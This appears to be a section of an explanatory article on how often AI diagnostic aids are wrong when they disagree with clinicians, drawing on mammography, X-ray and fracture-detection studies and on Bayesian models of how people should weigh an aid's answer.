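In the spine study, the orthopaedists sometimes abandoned an answer that they and the aid had both given. This corrected 10 mistakes and introduced 16, a net loss of six right answers. But when they overrode the aid, they corrected 45 of its mistakes and replaced nine of its right answers with wrong ones, a net gain of 36. Their final decisions were therefore right in 30 more cases than the aid's answers. Campagner and colleagues prove that, in general, a pair outperforms both its members if the net gain from overriding the aid and the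 net gain from giving way to it each exceed the net loss from abandoning shared answers.

In all four studies where the pair fell short, the aid was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap". A pair may fail to outperform a strong aid if the person can't tell when it errs. They also suggest that people who rely too much on a strong aid stop correcting it. Their counts support the first idea better, because the clinicians in those four studies kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements. Their usual mistake was to override the aid too often.

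A stronger aid makes overriding harder to justify. In the four studies, the aid was wrong in only 32% to 44% of disagreements, so the clinicians had to pick out the ones where it was wrong. In the other three, it was wrong in 52% to 58%, so even random overrides would have met the first condition, and the clinicians had to be selective about when to defer to the aid.

In every study, clinicians were somewhat selective about when they held out against the aid. The likelihood ratio of holding out measures this selectivity. It is the rate at which they kept their answer when the aid was wrong, divided by the rate when it was right. The ratio was between 1.1 and 1.5 in the four studies where the pair fell short, 1.2 for ulcerative colitis, 2.7 for colorectal lesions and 4.7 for spine X-rays. In the bleeding study it was 1.3, but it needed to exceed 2.1 for the overrides to be right more often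 than not. On average, the clinicians' reasons for holding out were much weaker evidence than a broken leg.

These figures may not apply to other aids. Only the spine and colorectal studies used real AI systems, and the other five simulated the aid's answers. The spine study was small, with seven orthopaedists and 12 images. Campagner and colleagues present the seven studies as an illustration of their conditions, not as a controlled test.

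### Can an aid that gives no reasons be a peer?

Many AI systems give an answer without any reasoning that the person could examine. By Elga's and Christensen's standards, such a system can still be a peer, or even a superior. Christensen imagines two people who can "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime. Neither can explain how, and both are very accurate but occasionally wrong. If they disagree, he thinks each should become less confident, because their records are equally good. Kelly also treats other people's judgements as evidence, just as the colour of litmus paper is evidence of acidity. In both cases, one needs to know only how reliable the evidence is.

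Opacity makes it harder to judge whether a special reason applies. The doctor who knows about last month's operation needs to know whether the aid had that information too. If it did, its answer may already allow for the scar, and her reason counts for less. In the restaurant example, Christensen can dismiss the $450 answer partly because he has good reason to think his friend skipped an obvious check, but a doctor often doesn't know which checks an aid has made.

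An explanation from the aid won't necessarily help, because it can persuade people to accept a wrong answer. Campagner and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can make people defer more. They recommend that aids instead report how reliable they are, including where they are most uncertain, and that people train on examples of the aid's errors. A doctor who knows that an aid often mistakes surgical scars for tumours can assign a likelihood ratio to her objection that it has flagged a scar, without knowing how the aid reached its answer.

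## When people and AI aids disagreed in practice, which one was wrong?

Researchers who have checked real disagreements found the aid wrong in anywhere from a third to more than 99% of them. Much of this range comes from factors already in the formulas, such as how common the condition was and which party raised the alarm. The rest comes from how each study decided who was right.

### Samples with many positive cases

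Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, had 17 radiologists in Singapore read the mammograms of 500 women twice. The radiologists first worked alone and then, after a month's break, with FxMammo, an AI program that marks suspicious regions and gives a risk score. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in half of the women, and the other half had gone two years without a cancer diagnosis. These are the disagreements by level of experience:

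| Readers | Disagreements | Aid wrong | Aid wrong when only the aid flagged the scan | Aid wrong when only the reader flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 consultants | 319 | 145 (45%) | 79 of 236 (33%) | 66 of 83 (80%) |
| 4 senior residents | 380 | 142 (37%) | 82 of 297 (28%) | 60 of 83 (72%) |
| 9 junior residents | 838 | 278 (33%) | 181 of 683 (27%) | 97 of 155 (63%) |

The table describes disagreements that remained after the readers had seen the program's answer. The program has only one record on the 500 scans, so all three rows should imply the same record. When combined with the readers' second-round results, they all imply that the program caught 79.6% of the cancers and cleared 90.8% of the healthy women. With the first-round results, they imply three different detection rates, from 71% to 78%. Seeing the answer may not have changed the shares much, since the readers' unaided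 accuracies and the formula for independent mistakes give 45%, 36% and 35% for the first round.

The program was wrong in a larger share of its disagreements with consultants than with junior residents, mainly because consultants made fewer mistakes of their own. Only the program was wrong in 7% of the consultants' readings and 6% of the juniors', while only the reader was wrong in 9% and 12%, respectively. Consultants also found 32% of the cancers the program had missed, compared with 21% for the juniors.

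The 1,537 disagreements are weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases would be. The program made only 74 mistakes on the 500 scans (51 missed cancers and 23 false alarms), and each could cause a disagreement with all 17 readers. A different set of 500 women could easily have given somewhat different shares.

Emergency doctors at a French hospital made slightly fewer mistakes than an AI aid. Parpaleix, Parsy and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of a combined musculoskeletal and chest deep learning-based detection solution*, ran Milvue Suite, a commercial program that looks for fractures and six other abnormalities, on the X-rays of 1,772 emergency patients. Doctors had read these X-rays without AI. The program was wrong on 211 patients and the doctors on 172, and both were wrong on 17. They therefore disagreed on 349 patients, and the program was wrong on 194 of them, or 56%.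 The formula for independent mistakes also gives 56%, and chance alone would produce about 20 shared mistakes.

In the French study, when only the program reported an abnormality, it was wrong in 157 of 189 cases (83%). When only the doctor reported one, the program was wrong in 37 of 160 (23%). Whoever cleared the X-ray was therefore usually right, whereas in Singapore whoever flagged the scan was usually right. One reason is that 35% of the French patients had an abnormality, while half of the Singapore women had cancer. Another is that the French study had more false alarms. Its doctors raised them on 12% of normal cases and its program on 14%, compared with 3% to 4% for the Singapore radiologists and 9% for their program.

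Always accepting the judgment that the X-ray was normal would have settled 80% of the French disagreements correctly, compared with 56% for always siding with the doctor. It would also have missed 76 abnormalities, almost twice the 39 that the doctors missed on their own.

### A similar program against a panel of specialists

Another version of Milvue's program did much worse on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones fragile. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, showed 336 X-ray images from 48 of these children to seven radiologists with a special interest in paediatrics. At least five of the seven contradicted the program in 86 instances, and the program was wrong in 76 of them (88%). It had missed a fracture in 52 and reported a false one in 24.

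Five radiologists who give the same answer are stronger evidence than one. When five or six of the seven contradicted the program, it was wrong in 50 of 60 instances, and when all seven did, it was wrong in all 26. The program would be wrong less often when it disagreed with a single radiologist. The average radiologist was right on 83% of examinations and the program on 75%, so if their mistakes were independent, the program would be wrong in 63% of their disagreements.

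The unusual patients also mattered. Pauling and colleagues cite a study in which the same product was right on 90% of adult cases, and its makers had not specifically trained it on fragile bones. The aid's record on ordinary patients would therefore have understated the chance that it was wrong about these children.

The program still helped when the radiologists read the images again with its answers in view. The average radiologist changed about 37 answers to match the program, and 83% of those changes were correct. In most of the changes, the radiologist withdrew a false report of a fracture. The program's poor record against a majority is therefore weak evidence of who is right when it disagrees with a single radiologist who is unsure.

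### Alarms that only one reader raised

A large Swedish trial bears out the earlier calculation that most lone alarms are false when the condition is rare. In the trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and Insight MMG, the AI program that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also tested, each read the mammograms of 54,991 women independently. If any of the three flagged a scan, a consensus discussion decided whether to recall the woman for tests. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, report what happened after each combination of flags. The last column below follows from their counts:

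| Who flagged the scan | Scans | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 flagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 10 |
| Only one radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 5 |
| Both radiologists but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 14 |
| The AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 283 |

By these counts, when only the AI flagged a scan, it was wrong 99% of the time, almost exactly as often as Transpara was in the German study described at the start. When only a radiologist flagged a scan, the radiologist was wrong 99.5% of the time. The consensus discussion recalled three times as many women after lone flags by radiologists as after lone flags by the AI, although the AI's lone flags led to twice as many detected cancers.

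Part of that lead comes from cancers that had not yet spread beyond the milk ducts. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that when Dembrower and colleagues counted only invasive cancers, 13% of recalls after a flag from AI alone found cancer, compared with 3% after a flag from a radiologist alone. That is about 11 women with invasive cancer after AI flags and 8 after radiologist flags, or 6 and 4 per 1,000 flagged scans. The difference per flagged scan could be due to chance.

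Scans flagged by two radiologists but not the AI showed cancer far less often than scans flagged by one radiologist and the AI but not the second radiologist (14 versus 97 per 1,000). One explanation is that radiologists tend to raise the same false alarms, so a second radiologist's agreement is weaker evidence of cancer than the AI's.

When a condition is this rare, the aid's share of the mistakes is close to its share of the alarms that only the person or only the aid raised. In separate comparisons with each radiologist, the AI disagreed 7,520 times and was wrong in 4,332 of those cases, or 58%. It had raised the alarm in 59% of the disagreements. It flagged 5.5% of all scans, and the average radiologist flagged 4.3%.

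In the Singapore study, FxMammo's lone flags were right 67% of the time. If FxMammo and the consultants kept the same error rates but only six women in 1,000 had cancer, roughly the detection rate in German screening, those flags would be right 1.2% of the time. The program's share of the mistakes across all disagreements would rise from 45% to 82%.

An AI aid can be useful even when it is wrong in almost every disagreement. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, a study from Yichang, China, covers 93,319 people, of whom 273 had confirmed tuberculosis. The software flagged 13,515 people and the radiologists flagged 679. The software caught 229 of the confirmed cases, including all 70 that the radiologists caught, so it was right whenever only a radiologist flagged someone. It was wrong about 98.8% of the roughly 13,000 people whom it alone flagged, but the other 159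 had the disease. Ignoring those flags would have missed more than twice as many cases as the radiologists found.

AI aids' all-clears are more reliable than their alerts. In the German screening study, Eisemann and colleagues found that 8,032 scans went to a consensus conference even though the AI program, Vara MG, had tagged them as normal. Twenty of those women had cancer, so the program's all-clear was wrong in about one in 400 of these disagreements. Its alerts were wrong up to 91% of the time.

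### How the aid's threshold changes the result

The same program can disagree with people in very different ways after a change of cut-off or X-ray machine. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google program in British breast screening. They first ran it on 115,973 mammograms from 2015 and 2016, then on new scans at two screening services, without letting it affect anyone's care.

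At one of the services, the program initially flagged 11.3% of women and the first human reader flagged 3.8%, so the program must have flagged at least 7.5% of women whom the reader had cleared. Screening found cancer in only 0.7% of women at that service. Even if the reader had missed all of those cancers and the program had caught them, the program would have been wrong in at least nine out of ten cases where it alone flagged a woman. About two weeks later the researchers raised the cut-off. The program then flagged 6.7% of women and the reader 4.7%, so the minimum share of women flagged only by the program fell to 2%.

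Kelly, Wilson and colleagues had set the first cut-off with data from 2016, and the program behaved differently on scans from 2023. In the older data, it had flagged 10.9% of scans from a newer model of X-ray machine and 6.3% of scans from the previous model. An estimate of how often an aid is wrong when it disagrees with a person can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the aid.

### When a person decides who was right

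Some of the highest shares come from studies that checked an aid against radiologists' finished reports. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, ran ChestEye Quality, a commercial program, on 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. The program examined each image, and a second algorithm checked whether the radiologist's report had left out any findings. The program and the report conflicted in 5,289 cases. A radiologist employed by the program's vendor judged that 47 of these contained a missed finding that mattered to the patient, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35. Most were lung nodules.

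By that standard, the program was wrong in 99.3% of disagreements, but this overstates its errors. The reviewer dismissed real but unimportant findings along with false ones. Some conflicts arose because the second algorithm could not match a radiologist's vague wording, such as "known extensive disease", to the program's findings. The reviewer also spent an average of three seconds on each case and had no earlier scans for comparison. Topff and colleagues cite an earlier study of 4,208 chest X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal. In that study, the AI found 103 relevant abnormalities and raised 591 false alarms, so 85% of its alarms were false.

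The aid had an even worse record in a study of lung nodules on CT scans. Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, compared an AI tool's output on 650 scans with the radiologists' reports and found at least one difference in 546 of them. Digumarthy, a chest radiologist, reviewed these and sided with the report in all but two, which would make the aid wrong in 99.6% of disagreements.

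That figure is probably too high. The researchers counted any difference in the number, size, position or type of nodules, so a scan could count as a disagreement even when the radiologist and the AI had found the same nodule but measured it differently. Serious disagreements generally involved nodules of at least 6 mm, but two of the published examples measured 4 mm and 2 mm. Digumarthy could also see the original report and the AI's output, and no biopsy or later scan confirmed which was right. The reporting radiologists had access to the AI's output too. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues think this could have hidden some of the AI's errors, because a radiologist might have copied them into the report.

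Side by side, the studies differ as much in how they settled the truth as in their results:

| Study | Who disagreed with the aid | Disagreements | Aid wrong | What settled the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | One radiologist at a time | 1,537 | 33–45% | Biopsy, or two years without a diagnosis |
| Parpaleix and colleagues | Emergency doctors | 349 | 56% | Radiologist's report, with a second radiologist if it differed from the doctor's reading |
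| Pauling and colleagues | At least five of seven radiologists | 86 | 88% | Two radiologists in consensus |
| Dembrower and colleagues | Two radiologists who cleared the scan | 1,886 | 99% | Tests on the 86 women recalled |
| Topff and colleagues | Radiologists' reports | 5,289 | Up to 99.3% | The company's radiologist, then the hospitals' |
| Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues | Radiologists' reports | 546 | 99.6% | One radiologist |

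If another person's judgment is used as the correct answer, the aid will be blamed for some disagreements in which it was right, because two people looking at the same image tend to make the same mistakes. For example, if the person is right 80% of the time, the aid is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the aid is wrong in 80 of 260 disagreements, or 31%. A referee who always backs the person when the person is right, and also backs them in 30% of the disagreements where they are wrong, will blame the aid in 134 of the 260, or 52%.

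Pauling and colleagues reduced this problem by giving their two referees earlier scans and the reason for each examination, which the seven readers did not have. But a fracture that the program spotted and that looked like normal bone to every radiologist would still have counted as the program's mistake.

Tests outside medicine often have answer keys that don't depend on the person's or the AI's judgment. In the earlier test with real and fake photographs, when most models disagreed with most people, the models were wrong 64% of the time. But the set contained six fakes for every real photograph, and the models erred only on fakes, so that figure would have been lower with fewer fakes.

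### Alarms that nobody followed up

A study can also go wrong by checking some answers more often than others, which statisticians call verification bias. In ScreenTrustCAD, 1,800 of the 1,886 women flagged only by the AI were never recalled, and the trial counted them all as healthy. It followed up women flagged only by a radiologist three times as often, so any cancers it missed are more likely to have counted against the AI.

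In this case the bias can't be large enough to change who was usually wrong. If the consensus discussion had recalled 14.2% of the AI's lone flags, as it did for radiologists, and 22% of those women had had cancer, there would have been 59 cancers instead of 19, and the AI would still have been wrong in 97% of its lone flags. Extra recalls would probably have found fewer cancers than that, because the discussion presumably chose the most suspicious scans first. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, Dembrower and colleagues acknowledged that the low recall rate might reflect less obvious signs on the scans rather than mistrust of the AI. They planned to count the cancers that appeared later in women the discussion had not recalled.

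Eisemann and colleagues' study leaves a similar gap. Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and we don't yet know how many of those women had cancer. Of the accepted alerts, 19% led to a cancer diagnosis. If cancer was just as common among the rejected alerts, the program would have been wrong in 81% of its alerts instead of 91%. The radiologists who had cleared a scan also sat on the consensus conference that decided whether to recall the woman, so they helped decide whether she had the further tests that could show they were wrong.

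Kelly, Wilson and colleagues show how follow-up can change the program's measured accuracy. The program caught 91.3% of the cancers found at the screening itself, but only 54.1% when they added every cancer diagnosed in the next 39 months, because it had missed most of the later ones. It had flagged about a quarter of those later cancers, in roughly 280 women, and without the follow-up these flags would have counted as false alarms. Counting them as correct lowers the share of the program's flags that were wrong from about 89% to 86%. Some of these hits were probably luck, since the program had marked the exact spot of the later tumour in only a little over half of them.

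Which cancers a study counts therefore affects an aid's sensitivity much more than its share of false alarms. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of AI programs for mammograms, found that two of six studies counted only cancers that screening had detected, while four also counted those that appeared in the next year or two.

A retrospective study is especially likely to count an aid's correct flags as errors, because nobody acted on them at the time. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that routine screening in Aberdeen found cancer in 106 of 10,889 women, and that doctors diagnosed 11 more with the AI's help. A study that ran the same program later on the stored scans would have scored those 11 flags as false alarms, unless the cancers had been found some other way.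 Goh and colleagues' sample has a related flaw. It included a cancer only if a biopsy had confirmed it within three months of the mammogram, which excludes most cancers that the original radiologists missed, so FxMammo had little chance to show that it could find them.

Disagreements are harder to settle in court, because a judge's decision can prevent anyone from learning who was right. Suppose a risk score predicts whether defendants will return for trial, and a judge overrides it 200 times. In 100 cases, the score rates the defendant likely to abscond and the judge releases them. If 40 abscond, the score was wrong about the other 60. In the other 100 cases, the score rates the defendant likely to return and the judge keeps them in jail, so nobody can tell whether they would have returned. The score was therefore wrong in 60 to 160 of the 200 disagreements, or 30% to 80%, and more cases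 of the same kind would not narrow the range. A high score also gives only a probability, so one released defendant who returns doesn't prove that the score was badly calculated.

### Checking only the disagreements

Because checking is expensive, researchers often ask an extra expert to look only at the cases where two readings differ. In research on diagnostic tests, this is called discrepant analysis. If the 80% person and the 90% aid from earlier have an error covariance of 0.04, they disagree in 180 of 1,000 cases. An expert who makes no mistakes and sees only those 180 cases will correctly find that the aid was wrong in 40 of them, or 22%.

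The problem is in the other 820 cases, which all count as correct although both parties are wrong in 60 of them. Because of this, the aid will appear to be right 96% of the time and the person 86%, six points too high for each. The difference between the two accuracies is still ten points, so the formula that uses the disagreement rate still gives the right answer for disagreements.

Even a referee's answer will be wrong if the referee sees only one kind of disagreement. Suppose this pair makes independent mistakes and half of all cases have the condition. Of their 260 disagreements, 130 are cases that only the aid flagged and 130 are cases that only the person flagged, and the aid is right in 90 of each. A hospital that treats the person's answer as the truth and re-checks only the aid's lone flags will count the aid as right in the first 90 but not the second. It will conclude that the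 aid was wrong in 170 of the 260 disagreements, or 65%, when it was wrong in 80, or 31%. Topff and colleagues also re-checked in only one direction, because the software looked for findings missing from the report. Their study shows how often the program's extra findings mattered, but not how often a radiologist reported something that the program had missed.

Parpaleix and colleagues had a senior radiologist re-check a different set of disagreements, about 190 cases in which the emergency doctor and the radiologist who later read the same X-ray differed. The senior radiologist changed the first radiologist's diagnosis in 18 of them, or about 9%. Nobody re-checked the cases in which the doctor and the radiologist agreed and only the program differed, which account for nearly all of the program's 194 lone mistakes. If a re-check had also reversed 9% of those, the program would have been wrong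 in 176 of the 349 disagreements, or 50% instead of 56%. The true number of reversals could be smaller, because two people who agree are more likely to be right than two who differ. But the gap between the doctors and the program is small enough that these unchecked cases could close it. Parpaleix is also a co-founder and the chairman of the company that makes the program, although assuming that the doctor and the radiologist were right when they agreed worked against the company's product.

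## Do people treat a disagreement as the calculation says they should?

Bayes' rule determines how far a person should move towards an aid that contradicts them. In experiments, people usually move in the right direction, but they give an accurate aid much less weight than its record justifies. Radiologists in one large experiment also seem to have ignored that they and the aid were looking at the same X-ray.

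### An aid that was better than most of its users

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. The experiment varied whether they also saw probabilities from the program CheXpert, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. CheXpert was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and had no access to the clinical history, which consisted of the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The radiologists gave a probability for each possible finding and said whether it needed follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

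Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so five chest specialists at another hospital set the standard. A finding counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%.

Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients once each, 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33, at a Vietnamese hospital group, read each of 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The other 35 read 50 patients without the aid and then again with it. The repeated readings show how a radiologist's view of the same patient changed.

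CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given a random patient with the finding and a random patient without it, CheXpert gave the one with the finding a higher probability 85% of the time. The best combination of its probability with the radiologist's would have raised this to 88%.

Seeing the aid's probabilities reduced the average gap between the radiologists' own figures and the aid's from about 21 percentage points to 17. But it did not bring their answers closer to the specialists' standard. With only the X-ray, their probabilities were 22.6 points from that standard on average, and the aid increased this distance by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.4. The clinical history reduced the distance by 0.9 points, a small but detectable improvement.

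The average hides gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the aid when it was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when it gave a middling probability. Extra information can't make someone's decisions worse on average if they apply Bayes' rule with accurate beliefs, so these radiologists weren't applying the rule, had inaccurate beliefs, or both.

How the aid ranks against the radiologists depends on the standard. If the standard is the other participants' unaided readings instead of the specialists' verdict, the aid beats only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, and showing them its probabilities makes them worse by 0.8 to 1.9 points. That standard probably favours unaided readers, because people tend to make the same mistakes. Under either standard, the aid did not improve the radiologists' performance on average.

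### Underweighting the aid and ignoring the overlap

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model that separates two explanations. Radiologists may give the aid's answer too little weight, or they may treat it as independent of their own reading although both rest on the same image. With w_H for the weight on the person's own reading and w_A for the weight on the aid's answer, the model is

posterior odds = (odds from the person's own reading)^w_H × (likelihood ratio of the aid's answer)^w_A

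If both weights are 1, this is Bayes' rule, provided the likelihood ratio accounts for what the person already knew. A person who underweights the aid has a w_A below w_H. A person who ignores the overlap uses a likelihood ratio that would be right only for somebody who had not looked at the X-ray.

Underweighting an aid cannot by itself make its help harmful, as long as people give their own reading its full weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks the odds of a finding are 1 to 1.5, so she would not report it, and the aid's answer has a likelihood ratio of 9. Bayes' rule raises the odds to 6 to 1. If she gives the aid about a quarter of its proper weight, she multiplies the odds by about 1.8 instead of 9. That brings them to 1.2 to 1, so she correctly changes her answer. Had she started from odds of 1 to 4, she would have ended at about 1 to 2.2 and kept her answer when she should have switched.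 She misses some corrections, but every switch she makes is justified, because she never moves further than the evidence warrants. Overweighting the aid can do harm, because it can make her switch when Bayes' rule says she should not.

Ignoring the overlap can move a person's estimate in the wrong direction. The two findings were present in about 15% of readings, so a 30% probability from the aid is, on its own, weak evidence that a finding is present, with a likelihood ratio of 2.4. But suppose a radiologist has noticed a shadow and thinks the probability is 50%, and the aid usually gives 60% for scans that look like this to her. Then 30% is low for this kind of scan, and her probability should fall. If she treats the aid's figure as independent evidence, her probability rises to 71%.

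The experiment contains this pattern. When the aid gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their own on average, whereas Bayes' rule would have lowered it. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how a person who ignored the overlap would react to the aid, and compared the actual change in error with the change that Bayes' rule would have produced:

| Reaction of a person who ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Actual change in error (points) | Change under Bayes' rule (points) |
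|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no further than warranted | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Right direction, further than warranted | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The actual changes almost cancel when weighted by their shares, so the average effect was close to zero. If people had followed Bayes' rule, the error would have fallen by about 8 points, roughly a third.

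In the version of the model that fits best, radiologists ignore the overlap and put a weight of 0.26 on the aid and 0.88 on their own reading. Versions in which they allow for the overlap fit much worse, and give a weight on the aid of 0.25 or 0.53, depending on whether radiologists also use information about the patient's other findings. The evidence that radiologists underweighted the aid therefore doesn't depend on which version is used.

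A weight of 0.26 is very low. In the earlier example, the person is 80% accurate, the aid is 90% accurate, their mistakes are independent, and the condition is present in half of all cases. When the two disagree, the aid is wrong 31% of the time. A person using the radiologists' weights would put that chance at 66% and keep their own answer.

There are reasons to be cautious about the model. Agarwal and colleagues did not register this part of the analysis in advance. The fitted model also predicts the right direction for all three changes in the table but makes them much too small. For readings where the aid helped, it predicts an improvement of 1.8 points, but the actual improvement was 9.5. Radiologists also varied a great deal, with 48% of them improving with the aid. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would gain, but according to a 2026 analysis by Daniel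 Martin, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should read each X-ray, given how radiologists actually behaved. For cloudy areas in the lungs, if a missed finding costs less than about $100, the aid should decide almost every case alone. If it costs far more, radiologists should read about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the aid's answer. Radiologists who followed Bayes' rule would do better if they saw it.

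### Cut-offs that move too little

The best possible use of an aid is easier to calculate in laboratory tasks, because researchers control how accurate the aid is. In three 2017 experiments, Bartlett and McCarley had about 110 people judge whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer before each image appeared. The instructions stated the aid's accuracy, and people learned after every image whether they had been right.

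People were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid, so they would have done better to copy its answer every time. Their cut-offs moved towards the aid's verdict, but only about half as far as they should have. These are the results for a person who is right 84% of the time alone, working with this aid:

| How far the person moves the cut-off | Overrides per 1,000 cases | Aid wrong when overridden | Final decisions right |
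|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 204 | 28% | 84.1% |
| Half the best distance | 88 | 48% | 93.0% |
| The best distance | 35 | 72% | 94.9% |

Someone who moves the cut-off half as far as the calculation says contradicts the aid two and a half times as often as they should, and is wrong slightly more than half of those times. The actual participants did worse than the middle row shows, perhaps because some of them moved their cut-offs much less than average.

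In two of the three experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence. Someone who used these numbers well could have beaten anyone who had only the aid's verdicts, but people did no better with the numbers than without them. Awarding points for right answers did not clearly help either. Bartlett and McCarley, in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, later presented the aid's judgements in different formats and found that the format did not affect how much people depended on the aid. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports that people looking for knives in X-rays of luggage made similarly poor use of an aid that was 93% accurate. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reported that two people combined their judgements much more efficiently than a person and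 an aid did.

*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) calls the habit of moving the cut-off too little "sluggish". But the 2017 data fit another account equally well, in which people defer to the aid at a fixed rate, whatever they see. An override is extra evidence against the aid only if what people see affects when they override it. If they defer at random, this aid would be wrong in only 28% of the overrides. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the cut-off account because the alternative requires people's rates of deferring to be spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which they find implausible.

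Giving an aid too little weight reduces accuracy most when the aid is very good. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. People used the 60% aid almost as well as possible and the two better aids very inefficiently. By the cut-off calculation, a person who is right 84% of the time alone can gain only about half a percentage point from a 60% aid, so ignoring it is nearly the best policy. The same person could gain more than 12 points from a 96% aid. Giving every aid a small weight would therefore produce the pattern they found.

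### Counting the same evidence twice

The opposite danger is that people will treat the aid as an independent source when it repeats what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when this mistake, called correlation neglect, makes an aid harmful. It builds on experiments by Enke and Zimmermann, who found that people systematically neglect the correlation between sources they combine, and cites work that found the same mistake in financial decisions.

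In their model, a person and an aid each estimate a quantity, such as the size of a tumour, by averaging a set of equally noisy cues. The informational overlap, λ, is the share of the aid's cues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate each estimate is but believes the two are independent.

Suppose the person has nine cues, and general knowledge about tumours is worth one more. The aid has five cues, four of which the person also has, so λ is 0.8. The person gives a weight of 1 to general knowledge, 9 to their own estimate and 5 to the aid's, and divides by 15. The four shared cues then count twice, and the six other cues count once. Doubling a cue's weight quadruples its contribution to the mean squared error. If the error of a single cue is 1, the person's error is (1 + 6 + 4 × 4) / 15², or 0.1022. Without the aid it would have been 1/10, or 0.1. Although the aid has one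 new cue, its answer makes the person slightly less accurate. It also makes them overconfident, because they believe their error is now 1/15, or 0.067.

Let τ_H and τ_A be the numbers of cues the person and the aid have, τ_0 the worth of general knowledge in cues, and T the sum of all three. The general formula is

mean squared error = 1/T + 2λτ_A / T²

The second term is the penalty for overlap. An aid always helps if less than half of its evidence overlaps with the person's. If more than half overlaps, the aid helps only if

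τ_A > (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

In the example, the right-hand side is 10 × 0.6, so an aid with 80% overlap needs more than six cues to help this person. The next table multiplies all errors by 1,000, so the person alone always scores 100. The sixth column adds the underweighting that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, giving the aid only 26% of the weight its accuracy would justify if the two estimates were independent.

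| Aid's cues | Shared with the person | Aid alone | Best use of both estimates | Person counts shared cues twice | Person also gives the aid 26% of its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 166.7 | 97.0 | 102.2 | 97.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 166.7 | 83.5 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
| 10 | 8 | 90.9 | 87.8 | 90.0 | 93.4 |
| 30 | 8 | 32.3 | 32.1 | 35.0 | 51.1 |

When the aid is weak and mostly repeats what the person knows, double counting and underweighting nearly cancel, so a person who makes both mistakes does almost as well as possible. When the aid is much stronger than the person, underweighting does a lot of harm, while double counting does little.

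In the last row, the aid alone beats a person who counts shared cues twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues prove that, as an aid improves, it always reaches a point where such a person makes its answers worse. A perfect reasoner never makes them worse, because anything the person knows that the aid doesn't still has some value. There may be a range of aid quality, between too weak to help and better alone, in which the person and the aid together beat either one alone. In the table, the aid with ten cues falls just inside that range. The range disappears if λ is high enough, above 0.95 for this person.

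Nobody has measured λ in a real workplace. Under the model, it should stay roughly constant as an aid improves, as long as the aid keeps using the same kinds of data. It would change if the aid gained access to a new kind of scan or the person started to look at different things.

This mistake is understandable, because people can only allow for overlap if they know which evidence the aid used, and most aids don't reveal that. The damage is also limited. In the model, seeing the aid's answer raises a person's mean squared error by at most 12.5%, even if the aid adds no new information. Overestimating the overlap can be worse, as with the pair whose accuracy fell by eight points because someone believed their evidence was much more correlated than it was. According to Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, Levy and Razin showed that double counting can even improve the result of an election, because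 voters who overrate their evidence rely less on their existing preferences.

### Judging an aid by how often it agrees

In many jobs, people rarely find out who was right. A radiologist may have to judge an aid mostly by how often it agrees with her.

If a person is usually right and an aid's mistakes are independent of theirs, the aid's agreement with them is evidence that it is accurate. For example, if the person is right on 80% of yes/no questions and the aid agrees with them on 74%, the aid's accuracy is (0.74 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 90%. A person with no other information would therefore be right to trust an aid more when it agrees with them more often.

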